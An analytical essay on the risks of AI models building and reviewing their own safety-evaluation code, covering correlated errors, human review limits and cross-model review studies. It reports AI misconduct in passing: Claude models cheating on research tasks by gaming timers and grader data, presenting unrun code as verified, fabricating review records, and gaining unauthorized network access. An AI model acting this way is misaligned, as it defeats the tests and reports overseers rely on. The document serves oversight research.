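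In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Opus 4.6, its report on the model's abilities and safety, that staff had used the model extensively through Claude Code to debug its evaluation infrastructure, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. Opus 4.6 was therefore both an author model and the subject model, an even closer relationship than that between a model and its successor.

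Anthropic identified a risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, could influence the infrastructure meant to measure it. The company thought this risk was small because it considers its current training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also warned that teams under pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and said it was developing mitigations.

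Both reasons concern the model's goals, so neither addresses innocent shared errors. A model with good goals can still write a parser that suits its own way of answering, or misread an instruction and then test for the misreading. Later system cards describe innocent-looking mistakes of this general type. In a session Anthropic described in April, Claude Mythos Preview reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target number of tokens for the number processed. In another, described in June, Claude Mythos 5 translated a bank of safety evaluation prompts into six languages and presented its code as verified, although the code had changed since the last run. The user had to push it to run the final version.

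The second reason is also partly circular. Some of the tests that found no misaligned goals may have run on infrastructure that Opus 4.6 had debugged. Anthropic doesn't say which evaluations the model worked on, so it is hard to tell how much this matters. Several outside groups also tested the model, which makes the argument less circular.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the two reasons, which Anthropic also used in a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but doesn't discuss the debugging. METR mostly agreed that the training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and agreed that Anthropic had found no evidence of them. It was uncertain about the further claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Overall, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was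 very low but not negligible. Innocent errors were largely outside the scope of both reports, because the threat Anthropic assessed was a model that takes advantage of its access.

Other critics focused on the evaluation process. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a future Opus 5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about a later model, comes closest to the problem of shared errors. It points out that Claude Opus 4.7 summarized its successor's training transcripts and scored how well the successor followed Anthropic's written principles. A variant of Opus 4.7 was also one of the two models that investigated the successor's behavior. Agreement between two such similar models may show only that the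 family is consistent.

Anthropic checked whether the judge gave higher scores to work labeled as Claude's and found little sign of bias. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that this test can detect only favoritism triggered by the label. The objection seems right, since a judge that overlooks a certain mistake will overlook it whatever the label says. But the essay doesn't measure how many verdicts would change with judges from other model families, and it acknowledges that outside testing narrows the concern.

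Anthropic's system cards from April, June and September 2026 have no section on evaluation integrity like the one in the February card, but Anthropic has continued to use Claude to build evaluation software. In June, it described an evaluation of long-form fiction whose software Claude had built over several sessions. Claude then ran the evaluation on four model versions and added error handling after a crash. Anthropic presented this as an example of ordinary internal use.

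### Which errors make a model look safer

Whether an error is dangerous depends on what the test measures.

| What the test measures | Effect of a false fail | Effect of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability, such as breaking into a network | The model looks less dangerous than it is | The model looks more dangerous than it is |
| Safe behavior, such as staying within its permissions | The model looks less safe than it is | The model looks safer than it is |

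A grader that is lenient toward models from its own family can therefore exaggerate the danger on a test of dangerous abilities, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards, and understate misconduct on a test of behavior. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs and the grader misses 40% of those, the reported rate is 6%.

A predecessor's mistakes can also lower its successor's score. As the benchmark example with 12 wrong reference answers showed, a successor that no longer makes those mistakes can lose points for correct answers. On a test of dangerous abilities, this would make the better model look less dangerous than the one it replaced.

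False fails matter most when a developer uses a test to rule out an ability. Anthropic used to do this with a set of AI research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them lacked abilities it would need to speed up AI research substantially. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached the threshold on every task except writing a compiler, where it passed 85.3% of the complex tests and the threshold was 90%. By the score formula, a false-fail rate of 5.2% would reduce a true pass rate of 90% to 85.3%, assuming no false passes. There is no sign that the compiler tests had such errors, and Anthropic no longer relies on these tasks, but a small error rate can matter when a score is close to a threshold.

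Known problems in Anthropic's evaluations can skew results in either direction. In April, Anthropic reported a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even if they could handle a million. Such a limit can make a model look less capable than it is. The company reran the affected tests for Opus 4.6 and said its earlier conclusions still held.

An error in another experiment probably made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Both changes make sense, because an error that went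 unnoticed until after publication is evidence about the checking process as well as the result.

Human checks of scores may be better at catching false passes than false fails. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on the research tasks. It moved computation out of the part of a program that the harness timed, and it trained a forecasting model on the grader's test data. Anthropic automatically scans every transcript for cheating, refusals and faults in the tools or environment, and people also checked every run that got the maximum score. The human check guards against overstating ability, but the automatic scan is the main protection against harness errors that lower scores, which are the more dangerous kind on a rule-out test.

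### Errors that carry over into later comparisons

Developers reuse harnesses to compare new models with old ones. A mistake in the harness then affects every later comparison until someone finds it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a bug that had affected all past runs of one evaluation, in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster. The virtual machines had different processors, so the measured speed depended partly on which processor a run got. Anthropic switched to a single type of processor and repeated the test about 30 times for each model.

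| Model | Published speedup | Speedup after the fix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× | +32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× | −0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× | +2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× | +59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× | +46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× | +43% |

The new results reversed the order of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and raised Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 from 41% to 98%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, and the published figures are also uncertain. In April, Anthropic had given 34× for Opus 4.6 and 51.91× for Mythos Preview. With those figures, the lead would have grown less, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would still have changed places.

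The fix doesn't seem to have changed any conclusion about danger on this test. The threshold was a speedup of more than 4×, and Claude Opus 4 remained just below it. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the faulty set-up, and the cause was a hardware setting rather than a mistaken belief that two models shared. The case is direct evidence that a harness error can last through many model comparisons, but not of how often shared errors do.

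Correcting an old harness can also mislead if the developer doesn't retest the older models. Mythos 5 achieved 69.61× on the corrected test. This would look like a 64% improvement over the published 42.42× for Mythos Preview, but the improvement is only 14% when both models' scores are corrected. A developer watching for a sudden acceleration in AI progress could have mistaken the effect of the bug fix for an acceleration.

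Errors can spread further when a developer combines many scores into one. Anthropic tracks progress with a capability index based on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In June, it cited the index as part of its evidence that AI wasn't yet dramatically speeding up its research. Anthropic calculated the index's error bars by recomputing it 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. A fault in one benchmark would be absent from about a fifth of the recalculations and would widen the error bars if its effect were large. But if most of the internal benchmarks relied on the same faulty code, the fault would affect every recalculation, and the error bars might not change at all. Anthropic also tested the index by removing whole families of benchmarks, which would be more likely to reveal a shared fault confined to one family.

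### Evidence that is wrong together

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a more general argument about evidence with a common source. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to research whether the next is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. People or agents then combine the results into an overall safety assessment of how likely the new model is to be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, so their argument covers the unintentional errors that Anthropic's reassurance leaves out.

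Every piece of evidence has some uncertainty. Many favorable results make a strong case if their uncertainties are independent, but they can all mislead together if they depend on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers suggesting that a model isn't scheming, all of which rely on the same theory of how models behave. Each paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but someone who treats them as ten independent findings will still be overconfident, because the theory may be wrong.

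Bowkis and colleagues say such correlation arises because agents share weights and training, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share assumptions and methods. If one model wrote several harnesses, its training would introduce correlation, and any code the harnesses shared would add more.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer runs three evaluations of a dangerous ability, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading, meaning that it would clear a model that is in fact dangerous. If their errors are independent, all three are misleading with probability

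0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose that 30% of each evaluation's error probability comes from shared code. There is then a 3% chance of a fault that makes all three misleading. Otherwise, each is misleading independently with probability q, which must satisfy 0.03 + 0.97q = 0.10 to keep the total at 10%. This gives q = 7.2%, so

P(all three misleading) = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072³ ≈ 3.0%

This is about 30 times the probability under independence, even though each evaluation is exactly as reliable as before.

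The effect on a safety conclusion depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing. Suppose the developer initially puts this chance at 20%, and a safe model always passes. The table gives the chance that a model cleared by every evaluation is dangerous.

| Evaluations that cleared the model | Chance that it is still dangerous |
|---|---|
| One | 2.4% |
| Three, with independent errors | 0.025% |
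| Three, with shared code | 0.75% |
| One hundred, with the same shared code | 0.74% |
| Three with shared code and one with separate code | 0.08% |

The three evaluations with shared code are still better than one, but a developer who assumes their errors are independent would report a risk of 1 in 4,000 when the actual risk is about 1 in 130. Adding 97 more evaluations with the same code would barely reduce the risk, while adding one with independent errors would cut it by about 90%.

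The 30% in this example is invented, and nobody has measured the figure for real harnesses. The example implies a correlation of 0.28 between any two evaluations, which is near the low end of the correlations reported earlier for models' answers and judgments, but harness code may behave differently. Bowkis and colleagues show how an assessment can go wrong, but they don't estimate how large the effect is or how often it occurs.

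Measuring the correlation between pairs of evaluations may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. For instance, three evaluations could each be misleading in 10% of cases, and each pair could be misleading together in 1%, as expected if they were independent. But if that 1% is the same cases for every pair, all three are misleading together in 1% of cases instead of 0.1%.

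Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once. Similarly, evaluations that share a harness could all become unreliable if a successor learned a shortcut that their grader accepts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping the dependencies between pieces of evidence with Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain claims by probability. Such a map can include only dependencies that someone has noticed. Relying on a few key studies would simplify the map, but the conclusion would then depend on whoever chose them.

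### Evidence from outside the harness

Safety conclusions rarely depend on one company's harness alone. Some of the other evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 came from experiments with people. In a trial on biological weapons risk, Anthropic compared how much Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 helped participants. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful, and participants who used it made critical errors slightly more often. The resulting protocols were not viable. A parser bug in an automated test couldn't have caused this result, though people can also make grading mistakes. Anthropic still considered the conclusion less clear than it would have liked.

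Outside testing is valuable for a similar reason, because other organizations often use their own tasks and code. The UK AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Apollo Research and Andon Labs all tested Opus 4.6. The organization behind ARC-AGI also scored the model on its private puzzles. Such testing can find problems that a developer misses. For example, METR noted some low-severity misaligned behavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment hadn't caught.

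Outside testers often have less time and information than the developer. For Mythos 5, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend. According to the excerpt Anthropic published, these tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR's judgment also drew on information from Anthropic. The result supports Anthropic's conclusion but isn't fully independent of it.

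Outside environments can have faults too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfigured third-party environment had connected the models to the internet. When Anthropic announced that METR would investigate independently, it said the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The three incidents show that a set-up mistake in an evaluation can have real consequences and contribute to a change in a company's risk estimate, though they don't show a shared error.

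Evidence from everyday use depends even less on evaluation code. Anthropic's main stated reason for thinking Mythos Preview couldn't replace its researchers was that staff had used it extensively and it didn't seem close to doing so. A harness bug that lowered test scores wouldn't make the model worse at the staff's daily work.

But staff opinions can also be wrong together. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's judgment about Opus 4.6 relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the limit of most of the relevant tests. Five employees at first thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably could within three months, given better supporting software. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and doubted that such a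 survey would reliably catch new dangerous abilities.

Public use involves many more people and situations than testing does. METR said that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is good evidence against common and visible problems, including many that a faulty harness might have missed. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, and it comes only after release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on finding mistakes this way if a model is capable of serious harm, because the first mistake could be catastrophic.

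## Human review of AI-written evaluation code

A human reviewer of a harness can catch mistakes that the author model and its successor share, because people acquire their knowledge and their errors differently from models. In the calendar example, a reviewer who knows that 1900 was not a leap year would correct the reference answer of 2,922 even if every model in the family gave the same answer.

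*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides figures on how much human and AI reviewers' errors overlap. It uses 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change entered the codebase and missed the other half. Claude Opus 5, limited to five comments per change, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. If human and AI misses were unrelated, the two rates would be equal. In the formula for two checkers, the difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, compared with 0.26 to 0.46 between the errors of models from different families.

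The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the collection leaves out bugs that nobody found. Part of the low correlation may also come from inattention, since a reviewer who skims and misses bugs at random would have a correlation near zero with every model but wouldn't be much use. People and models also share some mistakes, such as the one about angles in the missile-program experiments.

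### What the reviewer has to see

Reviewers often can't tell from code alone whether it is right. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that broke trade conventions, such as dividing an annual insurance premium by 365 even in leap years. When models from three families reviewed functions without the relevant specification, their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was. A person would face the same difficulty with a harness that gives full credit for one success in four trials. They would need the specification to tell whether the developer wanted that rule or the AI misread the request.

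An evaluation's final report is an even poorer guide. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two systems that automate machine-learning research. In some runs, one system scored 100% on a task where wrong labels in the test data should have limited its score to about 80%. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

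The same study had a Gemini model look for four kinds of flaw in such research, with flaws present in half the cases. The model was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74.0% when it also saw the code and logs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives what appear to be updated figures of 53.7% and 81.5%. The auditor was a model, but a person who sees only the paper also lacks the information in the code and logs.

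Reviewers must also open the files they receive. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed reviews of published papers remarked that an AI reviewer had found problems in the raw code, which a human reviewer would not have opened. For a harness, the raw outputs matter as much as the code, especially the outputs that failed. By reading such outputs, Gringras found the parser that mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer.

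### Eight times as much code

Now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers have much more of it to check. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. But a reviewer has to read the extra lines whatever their quality. An engineer who still spends one hour a day on review can spend only an eighth as long on each line. Even if AI code is twice as wordy as human code, as METR suggested it might be, each function would get only a quarter as much time as before. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude.

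Reviewers in open-source AI projects already give less attention to each line of code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined 2,135 code repositories. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output rose by 183%. If reviewers had kept writing the same number of comments, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. The drop is therefore roughly what a fixed amount of attention would produce, although cleaner code might also need fewer comments.

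Counting approvals would not have revealed this decline, since people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, the same share as in 2024. Some people inside the companies have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Many agent-written changes have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) by agents in popular projects. Agents alone reviewed 7,625 of them, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034, so about 16% have a recorded human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites 61.4% as the share of agent pull requests without a human review record, but in these counts that is the share with no recorded review of any kind. The share without a human review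 would be about 84%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

### What automated review adds

Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached production.

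This detection rate applies only to bugs that had already escaped the checks in use at the time. Suppose a codebase has 100 bugs, of which the existing checks stop 80 and miss 20. The Claude reviewer would catch about seven of the 20. The analysis doesn't cover the other 80, so the reviewer might catch nearly all of them or very few. The sample is also limited to bugs that caused an incident. A parser that misreads commas doesn't take a service offline, so it would probably not appear in the sample.

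Yang and colleagues found a higher detection rate, 64.2%, for bugs missed by people, but review agents' detection was up to 25.5% lower on two large company codebases. In those codebases, only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Many harness bugs are also not visible in the change itself. For example, the parser for the calendar question looks correct until someone compares it with another model's way of writing numbers.

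On this benchmark, people and Opus 5 together found 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for Opus 5 alone. The benchmark contains equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers caught and missed, so the 50% figure for people alone doesn't measure their skill. In practice, though, automated review may replace human effort instead of adding to it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests, found that AI made reviews more efficient but not better.

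### How often people find planted errors

Better estimates of human skill come from experiments in which the researchers know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. Each person received two functions, each with a "silent" defect that the supplied automatic checks didn't reveal.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested a skill closer to reviewing a grader. They had 86 programmers judge whether a language model's assertions, which are lines of code stating conditions that must hold, were correct. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 developers used AI assistants for tasks with unstated security requirements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes older trials in which researchers inserted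 errors into scientific manuscripts before peer review.

| Study | Reviewers | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who know Python | Silent defects in short functions | Fixed 28 of 71 (39%) |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 Python programmers | Incorrect assertions | Judged 49% correctly |
| *From Preventive to Reactive* | 14 developers | Unstated security issues | 2 people noticed any unprompted |
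| *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* | Scientific peer reviewers | Errors or weaknesses in manuscripts | Found a quarter to a third |

None of these studies used evaluation code, and the tasks were often artificial. Detection in *Looks Fine to Me* ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different set of defects would have given a different average. Skill also mattered, with the six beginners fixing 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixing 57%, though both groups were small.

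In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done more than run the supplied checks, but often they had only rerun an example or asked the agent to check its own work. One function was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. A test with a cancelled charge would pass, while a test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases but failed to recognize it in five of those. They were also overconfident, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where the defect remained.

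In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers judged 74% of correct assertions correctly but did no better than chance on incorrect ones. Approval by such a reviewer is therefore weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If 10% of the assertions in a harness are wrong, about 7% of those the reviewer approves will still be wrong. Plain-language explanations did not help overall, so a developer can't assume that a model's explanation of the grader it wrote will help the reviewer.

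Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not help much either. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. They spent longer looking at the labeled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough reading. The study didn't measure how many errors they found. The label included the supposed prompt, which 14 participants used in their review, some of them treating it as a requirement to check the code against.

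Results like these lend some support to *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. It partly relies on the best agents' SWE-bench scores, which rose above 70% by late 2025. Those scores are weak evidence for leaving evaluation code to agents, because they come from an evaluation harness, and audits have found that many SWE-bench tasks accept bad work. A high score also doesn't show whether a reviewing agent shares the mistakes of the model that wrote the code. A person who finds 39% of errors is a poor reviewer in general but may still find some that a whole model family would miss.

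### Why agents' mistakes can be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues expect human reviewers to miss more errors in research by agents than in research by humans, partly because agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, where the subject model can see the name and infer that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Models can also recognize a text's author from subtle clues, which could reveal a test in ways no reviewer would check.

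Another reason is that training rewards work that looks right to human judges. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes in a large harness. Five are obvious, and reviewers catch 80% of them. The other five are subtle, and reviewers catch 20%. Training on human feedback then reduces the obvious mistakes to one and the subtle ones to four. The harness has improved, since reviewers now miss 3.4 mistakes on average instead of five. But they catch only 32% of the mistakes instead of 50%, so a review without findings is weaker evidence than before.

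Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers may face pressure to check large volumes of AI work quickly, and that future agents may rely on arguments people can't follow. The last concern seems remote for parsers and graders, which are usually simple programs. Their overall argument is a prediction, and they don't compare how often reviewers catch human and AI mistakes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. This is some evidence that people make an extra effort with AI code, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they found more of the errors.

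### Choosing what to review

A developer with too few reviewers has to decide which parts of the harness they should focus on. Reviewing all of it leaves less attention for each part, and even review agents, which don't get tired, found fewer bugs in larger changes.

Random sampling is a good way to detect widespread problems in the code. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 5% of research projects would fail an audit, 45 random audits give a 90% chance of finding a failure. Similarly, if 5% of functions are faulty, reviewers who recognize every fault would need to check 45 functions for the same chance of finding one. If they notice only 39% of faults, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, they would need to check 117. Sampling is unlikely to find a single mistake, however. A reviewer who reads a tenth of a harness and notices 39% of the errors there has about a 4% chance of finding a particular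 bug in the parser.

Reviewers would use the same time better by reading only the reference answers and the code that determines the score (the parser, the grader, the defaults for missing answers and the calculation of the total). If this is an eighth of the code, they can give each line as much attention as in 2024. But scores also depend on code that doesn't look like scoring code. For example, the processor mix-up that affected Anthropic's speed tests was in the machine set-up.

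By reading transcripts, a reviewer can find errors from their effects, wherever the errors are in the code. This works best when the reviewer compares raw answers with verdicts for several model families. In the parser example, commas caused ten of the rival's 50 failures. A reviewer who picks ten of the 50 failures at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one caused by commas, compared with 67% for ten transcripts chosen from all 100. A reviewer who read only the successor's failures would not find the error, because the successor doesn't use commas.

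Reviewers need a different way of choosing which answers to read if they want to find false passes. In the example with missing reference answers, three of the successor's 63 passes were false, so a reviewer who read ten random passes would have only a 41% chance of seeing at least one. Reviewers are more likely to find false passes among questions that the successor passes and a rival fails, since a mistake shared within the successor's model family would tend to produce that pattern.

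No experiment seems to have compared these methods on harness code. The table gives a judgment of how likely each method is to reveal some of the errors described so far to a careful reviewer who has the specification.

| Error | Full review | Scoring code only | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer that treats 1900 as a leap year | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Parser that stops at a comma | Possible | Possible | Likely |
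| Misread rule about retries | Likely | Unlikely | Possible |
| No test for dates in 1900 | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Grader that accepts a shortcut | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| File name that reveals the test | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |

The wrong reference answer is hard to find unless the reviewer works out the answer before looking at it. A missing test doesn't show up in a transcript because the faulty code passes. Reading both the scoring code and a selection of transcripts would cover most of the errors in the table, but some, such as the retry rule, need a wider review.

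Reviewers also end up with too many transcripts to read. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered it infeasible to check every transcript for cheating by hand, so it had language models score them against a list of known risks for each benchmark. A person could then read the flagged transcripts, plus a random sample of the rest to look for problems that aren't on the list.

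Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the reviewers' understanding instead of checking the code. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. If nobody can explain an important part, the company pauses any release that depends on it. For example, an auditor could ask what a parser does when a model gives two answers. If nobody on the team knew, that would show that no one had really reviewed the parser. But a team can fully understand its grader and still share a wrong belief with the model that wrote it. Nobody has yet tried such audits at a leading AI company.

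A developer can also test its own review process by planting errors. Suppose reviewers find 8 of 20 planted errors and 4 real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to find, there were about ten of them (4 / 0.4), and about six remain. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot, which is likely when the reviewers invent them. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

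## Review by a second model and mixed authorship

A second model can read far more code than a human reviewer has time for. But its review protects against shared errors only if it doesn't overlook the same things as the author model.

### Four kinds of independence

Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the parser that stops at a comma, and a developer wants a second opinion on it. The developer can make the review more independent by changing the session, the model, the company behind the model, or the information the reviewer gets.

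| Change | Example | What author and reviewer still share |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Opus 4.5 reviews the parser in a new conversation | All their training |
| Different model | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews it | Their family's data and methods |
| Different company | GPT-5.5 reviews it | Much of the public text they learned from |
| Different information | The reviewer also sees real outputs from several models | Whatever training they have in common |

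For this parser, showing the reviewer real outputs would probably help most. A reviewer that sees "2,921" among them can notice the problem even if it would have written the same search pattern. A model from another company could easily miss the problem if it sees only the code.

Different coding tools can share a model, and therefore its mistakes. In *VibeCheck* (2026), Kiro, Antigravity and Cursor all ran the same model, so they could agree on a verdict because they shared a mistake. Models classed as different families can also be related. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although one company trained both, so some of their cross-family results come from related models.

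### Two reviews of 150 planted errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) varied the session, the model and the information. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the work in ten set-ups, for a total of 900 sessions. Every reviewer except Opus 4.6 came from another company, so the experiment can't show how well a successor such as Opus 4.7 would have done.

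| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair's lead over two Opus reviews was statistically significant, but its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was not. The gain may therefore come mainly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews combined.

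The two models missed partly different errors. Opus 4.6 missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so both would have missed about 54 of the same errors if their misses were unrelated. They actually had 65 misses in common, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 in the formula for two checkers. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer found only two more errors.

Song also compared single reviews by F1, a score that balances finding errors against raising false alarms. Opus 4.6 scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the work, a difference that could easily be chance. Withholding the original request from the outside reviewers changed their scores by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, but Song didn't test these changes for significance. The choice of outside model mattered more. When given the request, GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and the lightweight Gemini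 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, which was lower than Opus 4.6's scores on its own work.

The advantage of an outside model may be smaller for harnesses, which consist mostly of code. On documents, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Opus 4.6 in a fresh session scored 24.5%. On code, Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher, at 40.7% against 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors in code but also reported more problems that matched none of them, some of which may have been real defects.

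### Records that Song couldn't verify

In Song's study, Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work in 360 sessions. The Claude session that ran the experiment copied the findings from these reviews into files and didn't keep the raw outputs. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song couldn't confirm that any review had produced those findings, and excluded the run.

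Excluding the doubtful run reduced a fresh session's apparent lead over the original conversation from 4.1 points to 1.5. The larger lead would have been significant in an uncorrected test. Song kept the other same-model records but describes them as unverified.

Two more faults, both in the scoring code, resemble those in evaluation harnesses. The code had counted 14 failed calls to outside models as reviews that found nothing, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in one set-up from 27.0% to 24.6%. It also gave credit for keywords that matched the Korean descriptions of the errors, but Opus 4.6 wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English in the run behind the main comparison. Opus may have found errors that the code didn't recognize, so the mixed pair's true lead over two Opus reviews could be smaller than 14 points.

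### Claude and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the reviewer can change the code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 contest problems, then reviewed their own programs and each other's. The reviewer was given the problem and the program, couldn't run anything, and had to return a complete final program.

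| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Review by Opus 4.7 raised GPT-5.5's result by 18.1 points, but GPT-5.5 reviewing itself raised it by 12.9. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed no more of the wrong ones than Claude did and broke many more of the right ones. Ten wrong programs are too few to rule out a benefit from a reviewer in a different model family. But the stronger model working alone did at least as well as every arrangement that included review, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the pairing from the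 difference in strength.

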